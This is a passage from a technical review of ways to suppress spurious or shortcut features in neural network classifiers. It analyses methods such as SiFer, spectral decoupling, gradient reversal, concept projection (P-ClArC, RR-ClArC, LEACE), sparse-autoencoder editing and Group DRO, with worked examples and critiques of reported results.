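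The last column is a rough measure of how much forgetting each setting involves. It is the weight of one forgetting step divided by the total weight of the main loss over the same interval. The two gradients can differ greatly in size, so the percentages are only useful for comparing settings. They vary by a factor of about 17, so none of the settings is a safe default for a new user. Forgetting is strongest on NICO, where the auxiliary network is attached lowest.

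For BAR, tuning on validation images from the test set made forgetting steps more than twice as frequent, each with a somewhat smaller weight. It also reduced the depth of the auxiliary network from 4 to 2. These are single tuned values from a large search, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

The depths used are hard to reconcile with the idea that the auxiliary network finds only simple features. If depth counts blocks, as the description suggests, the auxiliary prediction for BAR with training-image validation comes from four blocks of the main network followed by four of its own, for a total of eight, as many as in the whole of ResNet-18. For ImageNet-9 the total is ten, and forgetting changes six of the main network's eight blocks. In these cases, the auxiliary network has enough depth to use complicated features. Its main limitation is that the representation it receives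 was not trained to improve its predictions.

### Which features the layers contain

To see what the procedure does inside a network, Tiwari and Shenoy fitted probes on validation images and measured how well the digit and the object in CIFAR-MNIST could be decoded from each layer at different points in training.

Under ERM, the object fades in the later layers and the digit dominates. SiFer reversed this pattern. The digit became harder to decode from the early layers, where the forgetting loss acts, and the object became easier to decode from the later layers. The second change is more interesting because the forgetting loss does not directly train the network to learn the object. It is what one would expect if the digit had been displacing the object in the network's representation.

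Tiwari and Shenoy present these results as curves labelled ResNet-50, although they describe their standard network as a ResNet-18. The curves are good evidence for the direction of the change but weaker evidence for its size.

Work on simpler networks suggests caution about what the ERM probes measure. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) examined networks trained on CIFAR-MNIST-type data and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the normalised outputs of the last hidden layer. When the regression penalised large weights, the complex feature seemed to have disappeared. Without the penalty, the regression could still use the feature, but only with weights about 50 times as large.

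Under the proposed mechanism, training makes the simple features grow much faster than the complex ones, which are never directly erased but end up tiny by comparison. A regularised probe can therefore miss a feature that is still present. This is encouraging for the feature sieve, because if the network still weakly represents the object, shrinking the digit may be enough for ordinary training to amplify it. But a rise in decodability could then partly reflect a change of scale rather than new information about the object.

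On CelebA, gender was easier to decode than hair colour in the ERM network. With SiFer, gender became harder to decode and hair colour easier. Tiwari and Shenoy conclude that the method can find and suppress an abstract concept such as gender without anyone specifying it in advance.

Gender decodability fell most in the upper layers, even though forgetting changes only the lower half of the network in the tuned CelebA setting. One explanation is that an early layer contains only pieces of the concept of gender, such as edges around a beard or the texture of make-up, which a linear probe cannot easily combine. Suppressing some of these pieces would make little difference to an early probe but would leave the upper layers with fewer to combine. This would fit Delzer and Bender's view that gender is a complex feature, but the process is less direct than removing a simple feature from an early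 layer.

Tiwari and Shenoy also made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which regions of an image contribute most to a class score. In their six examples, three from BAR and three from NICO, the ERM network relied heavily on the background, while the SiFer network relied more on the person or animal. Six examples are too few to show how common this difference is.

### Which feature the network uses

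Decodability does not show whether a feature affects the prediction, so Tiwari and Shenoy also ran a version of the randomisation test. They used CIFAR-MNIST and a set of coloured digits in which every 0 is red and every 1 is green. In both datasets, the simple and complex features each predict the training label perfectly.

They trained a model for each choice of feature to keep. They left the training images unchanged but randomised the unwanted feature in the validation images, so only settings that made the network use the wanted feature would score well. This represents cases where someone can check a small validation set but cannot relabel or edit all the training data.

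In the table, "complex only" means accuracy after randomising the simple feature, and "simple only" means accuracy after randomising the complex one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset and feature to keep | Method | Complex only | Simple only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: digit (complex) | SiFer | 99.5 ± 0.2% | 58.1 ± 10.7% |
| | ERM | 57.0 ± 6.6% | 92.2 ± 3.9% |
| Coloured digits: colour (simple) | SiFer | 52.4 ± 1.2% | 99.6 ± 1.3% |
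| | ERM | 49.2 ± 2.6% | 96.3 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: object (complex) | SiFer | 62.4 ± 4.6% | 48.9 ± 1.9% |
| | ERM | 58.1 ± 1.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: digit (simple) | SiFer | 47.2 ± 0.1% | 99.8 ± 0.3% |
| | ERM | 49.2 ± 2.6% | 100% |

On coloured digits, SiFer trained the network to rely on the digit rather than the colour when the validation set favoured the digit. The network classified 99.5% of images correctly from the digit alone, compared with 57.0% for ERM. Its accuracy from colour alone was 58.1%, close to guessing, though this varied widely between runs.

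The result on CIFAR-MNIST is much less favourable. When the validation set favoured the object, SiFer completely removed the network's reliance on the digit, and accuracy from the digit alone was 48.9%. But accuracy from the object alone was only 62.4%, against 58.1% for ERM. If each figure comes from five runs, as in the other experiments, the difference of 4.2 points is a little under two standard errors, so it may not be a real improvement.

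The object determines the label perfectly in this dataset, so both methods left most of its information unused. SiFer closed about 25% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, and ERM about 16%. Yunis reports that networks trained on both halves of the image generally do use the photograph if one keeps only the top-ranked components of what they have learned.

SiFer probably reduced accuracy substantially on intact images, where the digit and the object agree. The digit contributes nothing by itself in this SiFer network, so the network's accuracy on these images is unlikely to be far above 62%, while an ERM network classifies them almost perfectly. In this experiment, suppression removed a feature that was useful in training, and the network gained very little to replace it.

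One possible reason is that the "complex" feature in the coloured digits was simply easy to learn, since a zero is easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck. Repeated forgetting steps may also have damaged the lower layers. Perhaps most importantly, the auxiliary network may learn the object once the digit has been erased, because the object is then the best remaining predictor of the label. The next forgetting step would then erase the object too. A suitable position and depth for the auxiliary network might prevent it from learning the object, but the upper layers would have to be able to compute the object from what remained. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

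When the validation set favoured the simple feature, SiFer mostly reproduced ERM. On CIFAR-MNIST, its accuracy from the digit alone was 99.8%, against 100% for ERM. On coloured digits, its accuracy from colour alone was 3.4 points higher than ERM's. This is useful, because a method that always suppressed the simplest feature would have failed here. However, it depends on tuning SiFer with a validation set already chosen to favour the right feature.

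The ERM results also change with the validation set, from 58.1% to 49.2% for the object in CIFAR-MNIST. Validation accuracy determined when training stopped, so the change probably comes from stopping at different points. ERM has the same entry, 49.2 ± 2.6%, on both datasets, which may be a copying error. The table also gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a mean of 99.6%, which is impossible because none of the five runs can exceed 100%. These problems do not affect the contrast between the coloured digits and CIFAR-MNIST, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

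### Falling back on ordinary training

Tiwari and Shenoy argue that SiFer should never do worse than ERM because the search includes the option of no forgetting, so if forgetting does not help, tuning will result in ordinary training. They repeat this in the 2024 article, where they "expect" to find settings at least as good as the baseline.

The search ranges in their appendix do not include that option. The forgetting weight α₃ is sampled log-uniformly from 0.1 upwards, so it is never zero. The interval F is at most 90, so every model in the search goes through forgetting steps.

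However, at the weakest available setting (α₃ = 0.1 and F = 90), a forgetting step has only 0.1 / (10 × 90), or 1/9000, of the main loss's total weight over the interval. About a third of draws for α₃ fall below 1, so a reasonably large search will include several models that are close to ERM. The CIFAR-MNIST result for the digit suggests that tuning can find them.

Training with these weights is close to ERM but not the same, because the nominal ratio of 1 to 9,000 between the forgetting loss and the main loss ignores the size of the gradients and so greatly understates the effect of forgetting. Once the main network fits the training data, the gradient of its loss almost vanishes, while that of the forgetting loss does not. Suppose the main network gives the right class a probability of 0.9999 in a task with two classes. The gradient on each logit is then about 0.0001, and multiplying by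 α₁ = 10 and by 90 iterations gives 0.09. If the auxiliary network is also nearly certain, one forgetting step has a logit gradient of about 0.5, which becomes 0.05 after multiplying by α₃ = 0.1, so the two totals are of the same order. The damage might still be small, because the main loss would counteract forgetting as soon as it caused errors.

The remedy is to add one run with α₃ = 0. The blocked gradient stops the auxiliary loss from training the lower layers, so in this run the auxiliary network has no influence on the main network, and the result is exactly ERM.

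Even this run would guarantee only that the chosen model is at least as accurate as ERM on the validation images. The model could still be less accurate than ERM on the shifted data where people will use it. The fallback protects against a loss of accuracy only to the extent that the validation set resembles those data.

### Later variants

Little work has built directly on the method. The workshop paper *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Joshi, Shah and Verma, 2025) proposes a modified feature sieve and two other techniques. One penalises correlations between neurons to make them learn different features. The other, Self-Supervised Augmentation, is a new way of building features. The paper tests its methods on a custom dataset, so its results cannot be compared directly with SiFer's on BAR, CelebA or NICO, and do not establish that the modified sieve improves on the original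 more generally.

In their 2024 article, Tiwari and Shenoy instead used the auxiliary network's confident mistakes to give some training examples more weight.

A related approach erases simple features from the data before training, so it needs no auxiliary network. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) compares two methods, LEACE and QLEACE. LEACE changes the inputs so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the label from them. QLEACE aims to do the same for quadratic classifiers, which can also use products of pairs of input values. The experiments measure how quickly networks learn from the edited data, using both the loss accumulated during training and the final loss.

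Linear erasure slowed learning and raised the final loss for every model and task, by about the same amount whatever the architecture, width or depth. Quadratic erasure usually had a larger effect on simple feedforward networks. On two modern image architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, it slowed early learning the most, but after about 16 epochs the loss dropped sharply and ended lower than that of networks trained on unedited data. The same happened in all the two- and three-layer networks trained on the CIFARNet dataset.

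*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* calls this "backfiring" and attributes it to higher-order information that the erasure added to the data. The networks eventually learned to use this information, which predicted the label better than the erased features did.

SiFer differs in that it erases features inside the network, keeps retraining its detector, and never uses the label in its forgetting loss. Nobody has shown that it backfires in this way, but its erasure also depends on the quality of the classifier it targets. The forgetting loss can make h useless to one auxiliary network while the upper layers, which the main loss trains in every ordinary iteration, learn to extract the same feature in a form that the auxiliary network cannot use. The sudden collapse after 16 epochs also suggests that a short training run can make an erasure look more successful than it is.

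## Other ways to suppress a feature during training

The feature sieve needs an auxiliary network and five tuned settings. Many of the alternatives are simpler because they add one term to the loss or one operation to a layer. In practice, the alternatives differ mainly in how much the user has to know about the spurious feature beforehand.

All of these methods can be described in the notation used for SiFer, in which h is the representation that the lower part of the network passes to the upper part. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and the network outputs a single logit z whose sign gives the predicted class. Some methods minimise L₁ + λR, where L₁ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, R is a penalty and λ is its weight. Others replace h with an edited version, h′.

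### Spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proposes spectral decoupling, a method that requires no information about the spurious feature. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, R = ½z² for each training example.

The cross-entropy loss of one example is log(1 + e^(−yz)), and its gradient with respect to the logit z has size 1/(1 + e^(yz)). This is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability (yz = 0) but only 0.018 when yz = 4. Once a shortcut has raised yz to about 4 for most examples, they contribute very little gradient for learning other features. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation. They demonstrated it by training a small network to classify points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate.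 Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not change this, but spectral decoupling did.

With the penalty, each example's loss is lowest at a finite logit, where 1/(1 + e^(yz)) = λyz. For λ = 0.1, this gives yz = 1.63, or a probability of 84% for the right class. Training raises yz for examples below this value and lowers it for examples above it.

Suppose the bird's shape adds c to yz in every image, while the background, which is the shortcut, adds s when it matches the label and subtracts s when it does not. ERM can bring the loss close to zero with c = 10 and s = 5, since yz is then 15 or 5. The penalised loss has its minimum at c = 1.63 and s = 0, because both kinds of image have the best logit only at these values. But if the training set contains no bias-conflicting images, every combination with c + s = 1.63 has the same loss, and which one the network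 reaches depends on how training proceeds.

Pezeshki and colleagues analysed that course for very wide networks that behave almost linearly. With weight decay, the formula for the network's final response to a feature contains the square of the feature's strength, so a feature three times as strong counts nine times as much. With spectral decoupling, the strength cancels out of the formula.

They tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits in which colour matches the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so predicting from the digit's shape gives at most 75% accuracy. ERM scored 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. However, they tuned the settings on the test environment, so a user without such data may not reach 68.4%.

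The ERM network and the spectrally decoupled network both scored 9.4% on images with colour but no digit, so the penalty did not stop the network from learning the colour shortcut. The decoupled network was less confident when it relied on colour, and when a digit was present, the digit usually outweighed the colour. Spectral decoupling therefore helps a network learn neglected features but does not erase a particular one.

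On CelebA, with a variant that uses R = ½(z − γ)² and a separate λ and γ for each class, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. A separate target γ for each class can also shift the decision boundary in favour of the rarer class, blond, so some of the gain on blond men may not come from decoupling. The variant adds negligible computation but has four settings to tune.

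### A penalty on agreement with a simple model

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024) assume that spurious features are simple but predictive. They first train a simple model on the task, expecting it to learn these features. They then train the main network with the penalty R = I(P; S | Y), the mutual information between the main network's prediction P and the simple model's prediction S, given the label Y.

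This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the two predictions. It measures how much information S gives about P among examples of the same class, and it is zero if the predictions are independent within every class. Suppose the simple model predicts from the background, which matches the label for 95% of images in each class. If the main network also uses the background, the two models always agree and the penalty is 0.29 bits. If it uses the bird's shape and is always right, its prediction never varies within a class and the penalty is zero.

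The mutual information in the penalty has to be conditioned on the label. Without conditioning, and with classes of equal size, the predictions of the always-correct network and the simple model have 0.71 bits of mutual information, because both are related to the label. Penalising that would push the always-correct network towards wrong answers.

Hard predictions have no useful gradient, so Vasudeva and colleagues estimate the penalty from predicted probabilities. Using probabilities also helps when the simple model makes no training errors. Its hard predictions are then constant within each class, so a penalty computed from them would vanish, but its probabilities can still vary.

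The choice of simple model determines what the method suppresses. For Waterbirds, Vasudeva and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network. It could distinguish water from land backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy, but it could distinguish waterbirds from landbirds with only 60.4% accuracy when the birds were cut out of their backgrounds. When trained on the Waterbirds task itself, it scored 93.3% on the training images and 54.9% on a test set with balanced groups, where a rule based only on the background would score 50%. A linear model worked less well because it could not learn to recognise the background, and so did pretrained ResNets, apparently because they also learned to recognise the bird.

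With the shallow network as the simple model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 84.3%, and average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 88.6%. The method used no group labels in training, but Vasudeva and colleagues chose its settings using a validation set with group labels. The extra computation in training goes to fitting one small model and estimating the penalty.

They describe the method as not very effective on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 47.2% to 75.3%, but two other methods that train without group labels did better. They attribute the weak result to the assumption failing on CelebA, since neither gender nor hair colour is much simpler than the other. A shallow network trained on balanced data recognised gender with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour with 84.3%.

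They also prove that the penalty works in a linear model with several core features and one spurious feature, provided the spurious feature is more informative than any single core feature. As the permitted mutual information approaches zero, the weight on the spurious feature does too. The simple model in this proof can use only one feature, and it uses the spurious one. If it used a core feature instead, the penalty would suppress that feature.

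### Training against a domain classifier

If the user knows each example's domain, such as a hospital or a type of product, training can remove domain information from h. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues designed this approach in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for cases with labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled ones from the target domain, where the model will be used.

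They attach a domain classifier to h and train it to minimise its own loss, L_d. The lower layers minimise L₁ − λL_d, so they learn to help the label prediction and hinder the domain prediction. The update for their weights θ, with learning rate μ, is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L₁/∂θ − λ∂L_d/∂θ).

A gradient reversal layer between h and the domain classifier makes this easy to implement. It passes h forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) explained in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* that the layer has no weights of its own and that ordinary backpropagation can train all the parts together. The additional requirements are a small classifier and target examples.

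SiFer's forgetting loss pushes the predicted probabilities towards being equal, whereas gradient reversal pushes the domain classifier towards wrong answers. Gradient reversal also gives only a weak signal when the domain classifier is confident and correct, because the cross-entropy gradient is then small. Ganin and colleagues note that this can happen early in training, when the domains look very different, and that using a different loss can avoid the problem.

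A bound on the error in the target domain justifies the method. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, this error is at most the sum of the source error, the divergence between the domains, and β, the lowest total error that one label classifier can achieve over both domains. The divergence is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the best domain classifier, so it is 0 if that classifier cannot tell the domains apart and 2 if it always can.

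Domain-adversarial training reduces the divergence, but it can increase β by removing the core feature. If 80% of the images from one hospital show disease and 20% of those from another do, a classifier given only a perfect disease feature could still guess the hospital with 20% error, which gives a divergence of 1.2. Reducing the divergence to zero would require weakening the disease feature. Using the background of each Waterbirds image as its "domain" causes the same problem, because the bird's shape predicts the background with 95% accuracy and so is penalised too. Comparing domains within each class would avoid this, but it requires labelled examples from every domain.

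Ganin and colleagues report that the method outperformed the best earlier one on a standard set of Amazon reviews, where a model learns to classify sentiment in reviews of one type of product and is tested on reviews of another. This is evidence that the method helps when a whole domain changes, but the experiment did not test whether it can suppress one known shortcut.

### Masking channels

In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use domain labels, but they consider adversarial training unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their method estimates the mutual information between the representation and the domain directly, and gives the network a mask that can turn down individual channels.

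For each image, two small layers compute a mask m from h, with one value between 0 and 1 per channel:

m = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(BN(W₁h))), h′ = h ⊙ m.

BN is batch normalisation and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors channel by channel. The matrix W₁ reduces h to fewer values, which limits how detailed the mask can be. The three main parts of the penalty lower the mutual information between h′ and the domain, raise the mutual information between h′ and the label, and keep the average mask value small. Two further terms keep the representation similar when a channel's means and standard deviations are swapped between images to imitate a change of style.

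To estimate mutual information, the method fills a matrix K with the similarities between all pairs of examples in a mini-batch, scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes the entropy S(K) = −log₂ tr(K²). It computes a second entropy in the same way from the domain labels, and a third from the element-by-element product of the two matrices, scaled again so that its diagonal sums to 1. The estimate is the sum of the first two entropies minus the third.

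For example, a batch might contain four images, one with a tumour and one without from each of two hospitals, with all similarities either 0 or 1. If h′ distinguishes only the hospitals, all three entropies are 1 bit, so the estimate is 1 bit. If h′ distinguishes only tumours from healthy tissue, the product matrix has an entropy of 2 bits and the estimate is zero. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, so large batches are computationally demanding.

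A feature can still affect the model's output when its mask value is small. If the mask multiplies a channel by 0.1, the next layer can multiply it by 10 and cancel the reduction. The mask also acts on whole channels, so it cannot separate a core signal from a spurious one in the same channel.

Pei and colleagues tested their method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, by measuring tumour detection at a hospital outside the training set. Their method combined with IRM reached 84.3%, against 75.7% for IRM starting from an ERM network. The gains were similar with three other methods in place of IRM. But they give no score for their method alone or for ERM alone, and they do not remove the method's components one at a time, so the contribution of the mask is unknown. The description of the settings also numbers the weights of the loss terms differently from the formula,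 so anyone implementing the method should check them.

### Finding the direction of a feature

If someone labels the spurious feature on a sample of images, we can look for the direction in h that represents it. The resulting vector, v, is called a concept activation vector, and we scale it to length 1.

The usual way to find v is to train a linear classifier to recognise the feature and use its weights, but this can give the wrong direction. Suppose two units share the same noise, n, and only the first responds to a watermark, t, so that h = (t + n, n). The weights (1, −1) cancel the noise and detect the watermark perfectly. But adding a watermark to an image changes h along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from those weights.

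The covariance between h and the feature's label avoids the problem:

v ∝ Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄).

The bars denote averages. In the example this gives (1, 0), because the noise is unrelated to the watermark. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) compared such vectors with the true change in h when they added an artefact to images. For VGG-16, an older standard image network, the covariance vector had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change. Vectors from linear classifiers and regressions had similarities below 0.6.

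### Projecting the direction out

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, removes the component of h along v and replaces it with a typical value for images without the feature:

h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·r).

Here r is the mean representation of the images without the feature. This edit is added to a trained network as an extra layer. Depending on how the feature is distributed, the upper layers may need retraining on h′. Delzer and Bender point out that the lower layers must then stay frozen, or the feature may move to a different direction.

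The effect on the core feature depends on the angle between the two directions. In this example, the bird's type contributes (1, 0) to h for a waterbird and (−1, 0) for a landbird, and the background contributes v for water and −v for land. The example omits the last term of the formula because it is the same for every image.

| Image | h if v = (0, 1) | After projection | h if v = (0.71, 0.71) | After projection |
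|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.71, 0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.29, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.29, 0.71) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.71, −0.71) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

In both cases the background no longer affects h′. When the directions are orthogonal, the core signal keeps its full length of 1. At 45 degrees, the component of (1, 0) along v is 0.71, and subtracting 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has a length of 0.71. In general, a fraction sin θ of the core signal remains, where θ is the angle between the directions. At 10 degrees, only 17% remains.

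The loss matters because real representations are noisy. If each coordinate had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best classifier after projection would misclassify 2.3% of examples in the orthogonal case and 7.9% at 45 degrees.

No linear classifier on h can ignore the background and avoid this loss. To ignore the background, its weights must be orthogonal to v, and projection then changes its output only by a constant. Avoiding the loss requires either a different layer, where the two features are less entangled, or a non-linear upper part.

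Estimating v badly can do more damage than the angle itself. Delzer and Bender advise using images from a single class. Using all the classes of a balanced version of Waterbirds, with 95% of backgrounds matching the bird, would make the covariance pick up the bird along with the background. In the orthogonal case, it would point along (0.9, 1) instead of (0, 1). Projection would then remove almost all the signal from most training images. For example, waterbirds on water would end up within 0.08 of the origin, while waterbirds on land would be 1.41 away from it.

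P-ClArC had both good and bad results in experiments by Dreyer and colleagues. In one, they brightened hand X-rays from one age group, so that VGG-16 learned to use brightness to estimate age. Projection raised accuracy on brightened test images from 49.8% to 77.4% and left accuracy on normal ones almost unchanged. In another, they hid a message in the lowest-order pixel bits of skin lesion photographs from one class. With EfficientNet, a more recent image network, projection lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%, and accuracy on images with the message also fell. Projection takes very little compute, but its effect on clean images needs to be checked every time.

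### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, leaves h alone and trains the upper layers to stop responding to v. Dreyer and colleagues add a penalty equal to the squared slope of the logit in that direction:

R = (∇ₕz · v)².

If the upper part is linear, with z = w·h, the slope is w·v. Suppose the core and spurious directions are orthogonal, with v = (0, 1), and a network uses both features equally, with w = (1, 1). The penalty is 1, and training can reduce it to zero by moving to w = (1, 0), which keeps the core feature. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, even w = (1, 0) has a penalty of 0.5, and only multiples of (1, −1) have zero penalty. A large λ therefore removes as much core signal as projection does, but a smaller λ can keep more of it by leaving some dependence on the spurious feature.

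With more than two classes, the penalty applies to a weighted sum of the logits. If the weights are equal, the penalty can miss a feature's effect. For example, if a watermark raises one logit by 2 and lowers another by 2, their sum stays the same. Dreyer and colleagues therefore randomly set each weight to +1 or −1 for every image. Setting all weights except one to zero corrects a single class, which they did for ImageNet photographs in which a timestamp had become a shortcut for tench, a kind of fish. The class-specific penalty preserved accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks, whereas P-ClArC reduced it.

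The method needs the same labels as P-ClArC, and the layers up to h must stay frozen so that v stays valid. Computing the slope requires an extra partial backward pass, which made training VGG-16 about 20% slower. On the skin lesions with hidden messages, where projection failed, RR-ClArC raised the EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the message from 62.9% to 75.6%, but lowered it on clean images from 84.2% to 78.7%.

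The penalty measures the slope only at the training images. A non-linear upper part could in principle be flat around images with and without the artefact, yet change its output between them. Accuracy on images with the artefact added is therefore a better test than any measure based on the same slope.

### Linear concept erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced earlier as a way to hide the label from linear classifiers, can also hide a labelled spurious feature in h from them. Linear classifiers predict a binary feature no better than a constant guess exactly when the average h′ is the same whether the feature is present or absent, which means that the covariance between h′ and t is zero.

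Projecting out the covariance direction also achieves this, but it usually changes h more than necessary. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by the mean squared distance between h and h′. If k is the covariance between h and t, and Σ is the covariance matrix of h, the edit is

h′ = h − k · (k·Σ⁻¹(h − h̄)) / (k·Σ⁻¹k).

The fraction estimates how much of the feature each example contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along k. In the watermark example, with h = (t + n, n), t equal to ±1 and noise of variance 1, the fraction equals the difference between the two units, which is t. Subtracting it along (1, 0) leaves (n, n). Orthogonal projection would leave (0, n) and so also discard the noise in the first unit, which in a real network might be useful information. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for projection.

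LEACE needs labels for the feature and one pass over the data to estimate the covariances, but no gradient descent. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, if a unit is 0 when the feature is absent and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present, the unit's average is the same in both cases, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A later layer that computes the absolute value can recover the feature perfectly. The guarantee is therefore most useful when h feeds directly into a linear classifier.

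Correlation between the spurious feature and the label causes the same problem here as it does for projection. In the Waterbirds example with orthogonal directions, erasing the background across both classes would leave a core signal of 0.1 for waterbirds on water and 1.9 for waterbirds on land. Estimating the covariances on a sample with balanced groups avoids this problem.

There is little direct evidence that erasing spurious features in this way improves generalisation. The experiments in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* erased linear information about the label itself, so they measure how much networks lose without that information and don't test the effect of erasing a spurious feature.

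### Removing features of a sparse autoencoder

In text, a spurious signal such as the writer's gender may be spread over many words, and nobody may have labelled it. A sparse autoencoder can help to find it. This is a separate network that approximates h as a sum of many learned feature vectors, only a few of which are active for any given input:

h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + b.

The encoder computes the coefficients cᵢ from h, while the feature vectors fᵢ and the vector b are the same for every input. There are more feature vectors than units in h, and training minimises the squared error of the approximation, usually with a penalty on large coefficients (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*). People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

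A procedure called SHIFT uses these features to correct a classifier trained on a language model's representations. Suppose the task is to predict a person's profession from a short biography, and gender predicts profession in the training data:

1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Find the autoencoder features with the largest effect on its output.
3. Read texts that activate each of these features, and mark the features that concern gender rather than profession.
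4. Set the coefficients of the marked features to zero, which subtracts their contributions cᵢfᵢ from h.
5. Retrain the classifier on the edited representations.

An automated version replaces the human judgement in step 3, so researchers can also use the procedure to score autoencoders.

This edit can preserve more of the core feature than projection does. In the example with directions at 45 degrees, an ideal autoencoder would represent a waterbird on water as one unit of (1, 0) plus one unit of (0.71, 0.71). Setting the second coefficient to zero leaves (1, 0), so the core signal keeps its full length. The edit does not change inputs in which the marked features are inactive. However, real encoders estimate the coefficients with some error, and a single feature may combine the spurious signal with something useful.

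The autoencoder can also miss part of the signal. Gadgil and colleagues chose settings with which the autoencoder explained about 90% of the variance in a language model's representations. If the edit subtracts only the marked features, the unexplained part stays in h and may include traces of gender that the retrained classifier can use. Autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights also learn partly different features, so one may lack a feature that another has.

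Gadgil and colleagues therefore combined several autoencoders, either by averaging their outputs or by training each new one on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. The combinations removed spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder did. The researchers trained their autoencoders on 800 million tokens of text, so the method takes much more compute than a projection unless a suitable autoencoder already exists. Its advantage is that the user does not have to name the spurious signal in advance, although someone still has to recognise it among the features.

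## Reweighting and group-robust training

All the methods so far make a network use a feature less. The main alternative leaves the features alone and changes how much each training example counts. ERM minimises the plain average of the losses, while a reweighting method minimises

Σ wᵢ · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ),

with larger weights wᵢ for bias-conflicting examples. If all four Waterbirds groups have the same total weight, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, so a network that relies on the background no longer has a low training loss. Reweighting methods differ mainly in how they find the conflicting examples.

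### Group DRO

The simplest case is the one in which someone has labelled the group of every training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, then minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and adjusts it gradually. With mini-batches, each step works like this:

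1. Compute the average loss L of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q by exp(ηL), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network with the gradient of Σ qL.

Suppose two groups have equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. Step 2 gives 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.55 and 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.82, and dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.88 after five updates and 0.98 after ten. In practice the extra weight lowers that group's loss, which slows the shift.

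Adjusting group weights during training, as Group DRO does, can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Fixed weights that give every group equal importance don't account for how hard each group is to fit. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with Group DRO.

Group DRO also needs strong regularisation. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has no worst group to prioritise. With ordinary settings on CelebA, Group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from memorising the small groups, and Group DRO then reached 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%.

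Small groups still generalise worse than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Learning from Failure

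When group labels are unavailable, a network's own mistakes can help to locate the examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first trained networks on coloured digits, with colour and digit agreeing in 99% of the training images. When the digit was the label, ERM reached 50.3% on a balanced test set, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When colour was the label, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. The correlation reduced accuracy only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn. The loss on the other examples then soon dropped to almost zero, while the loss on the conflicting examples rose at first and fell only later.

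Learning from Failure uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The first, called the biased network, minimises (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability it gives to the labelled class and k is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^k. With k = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples it already predicts correctly with high probability, and little from those that contradict the shortcut.

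The other network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

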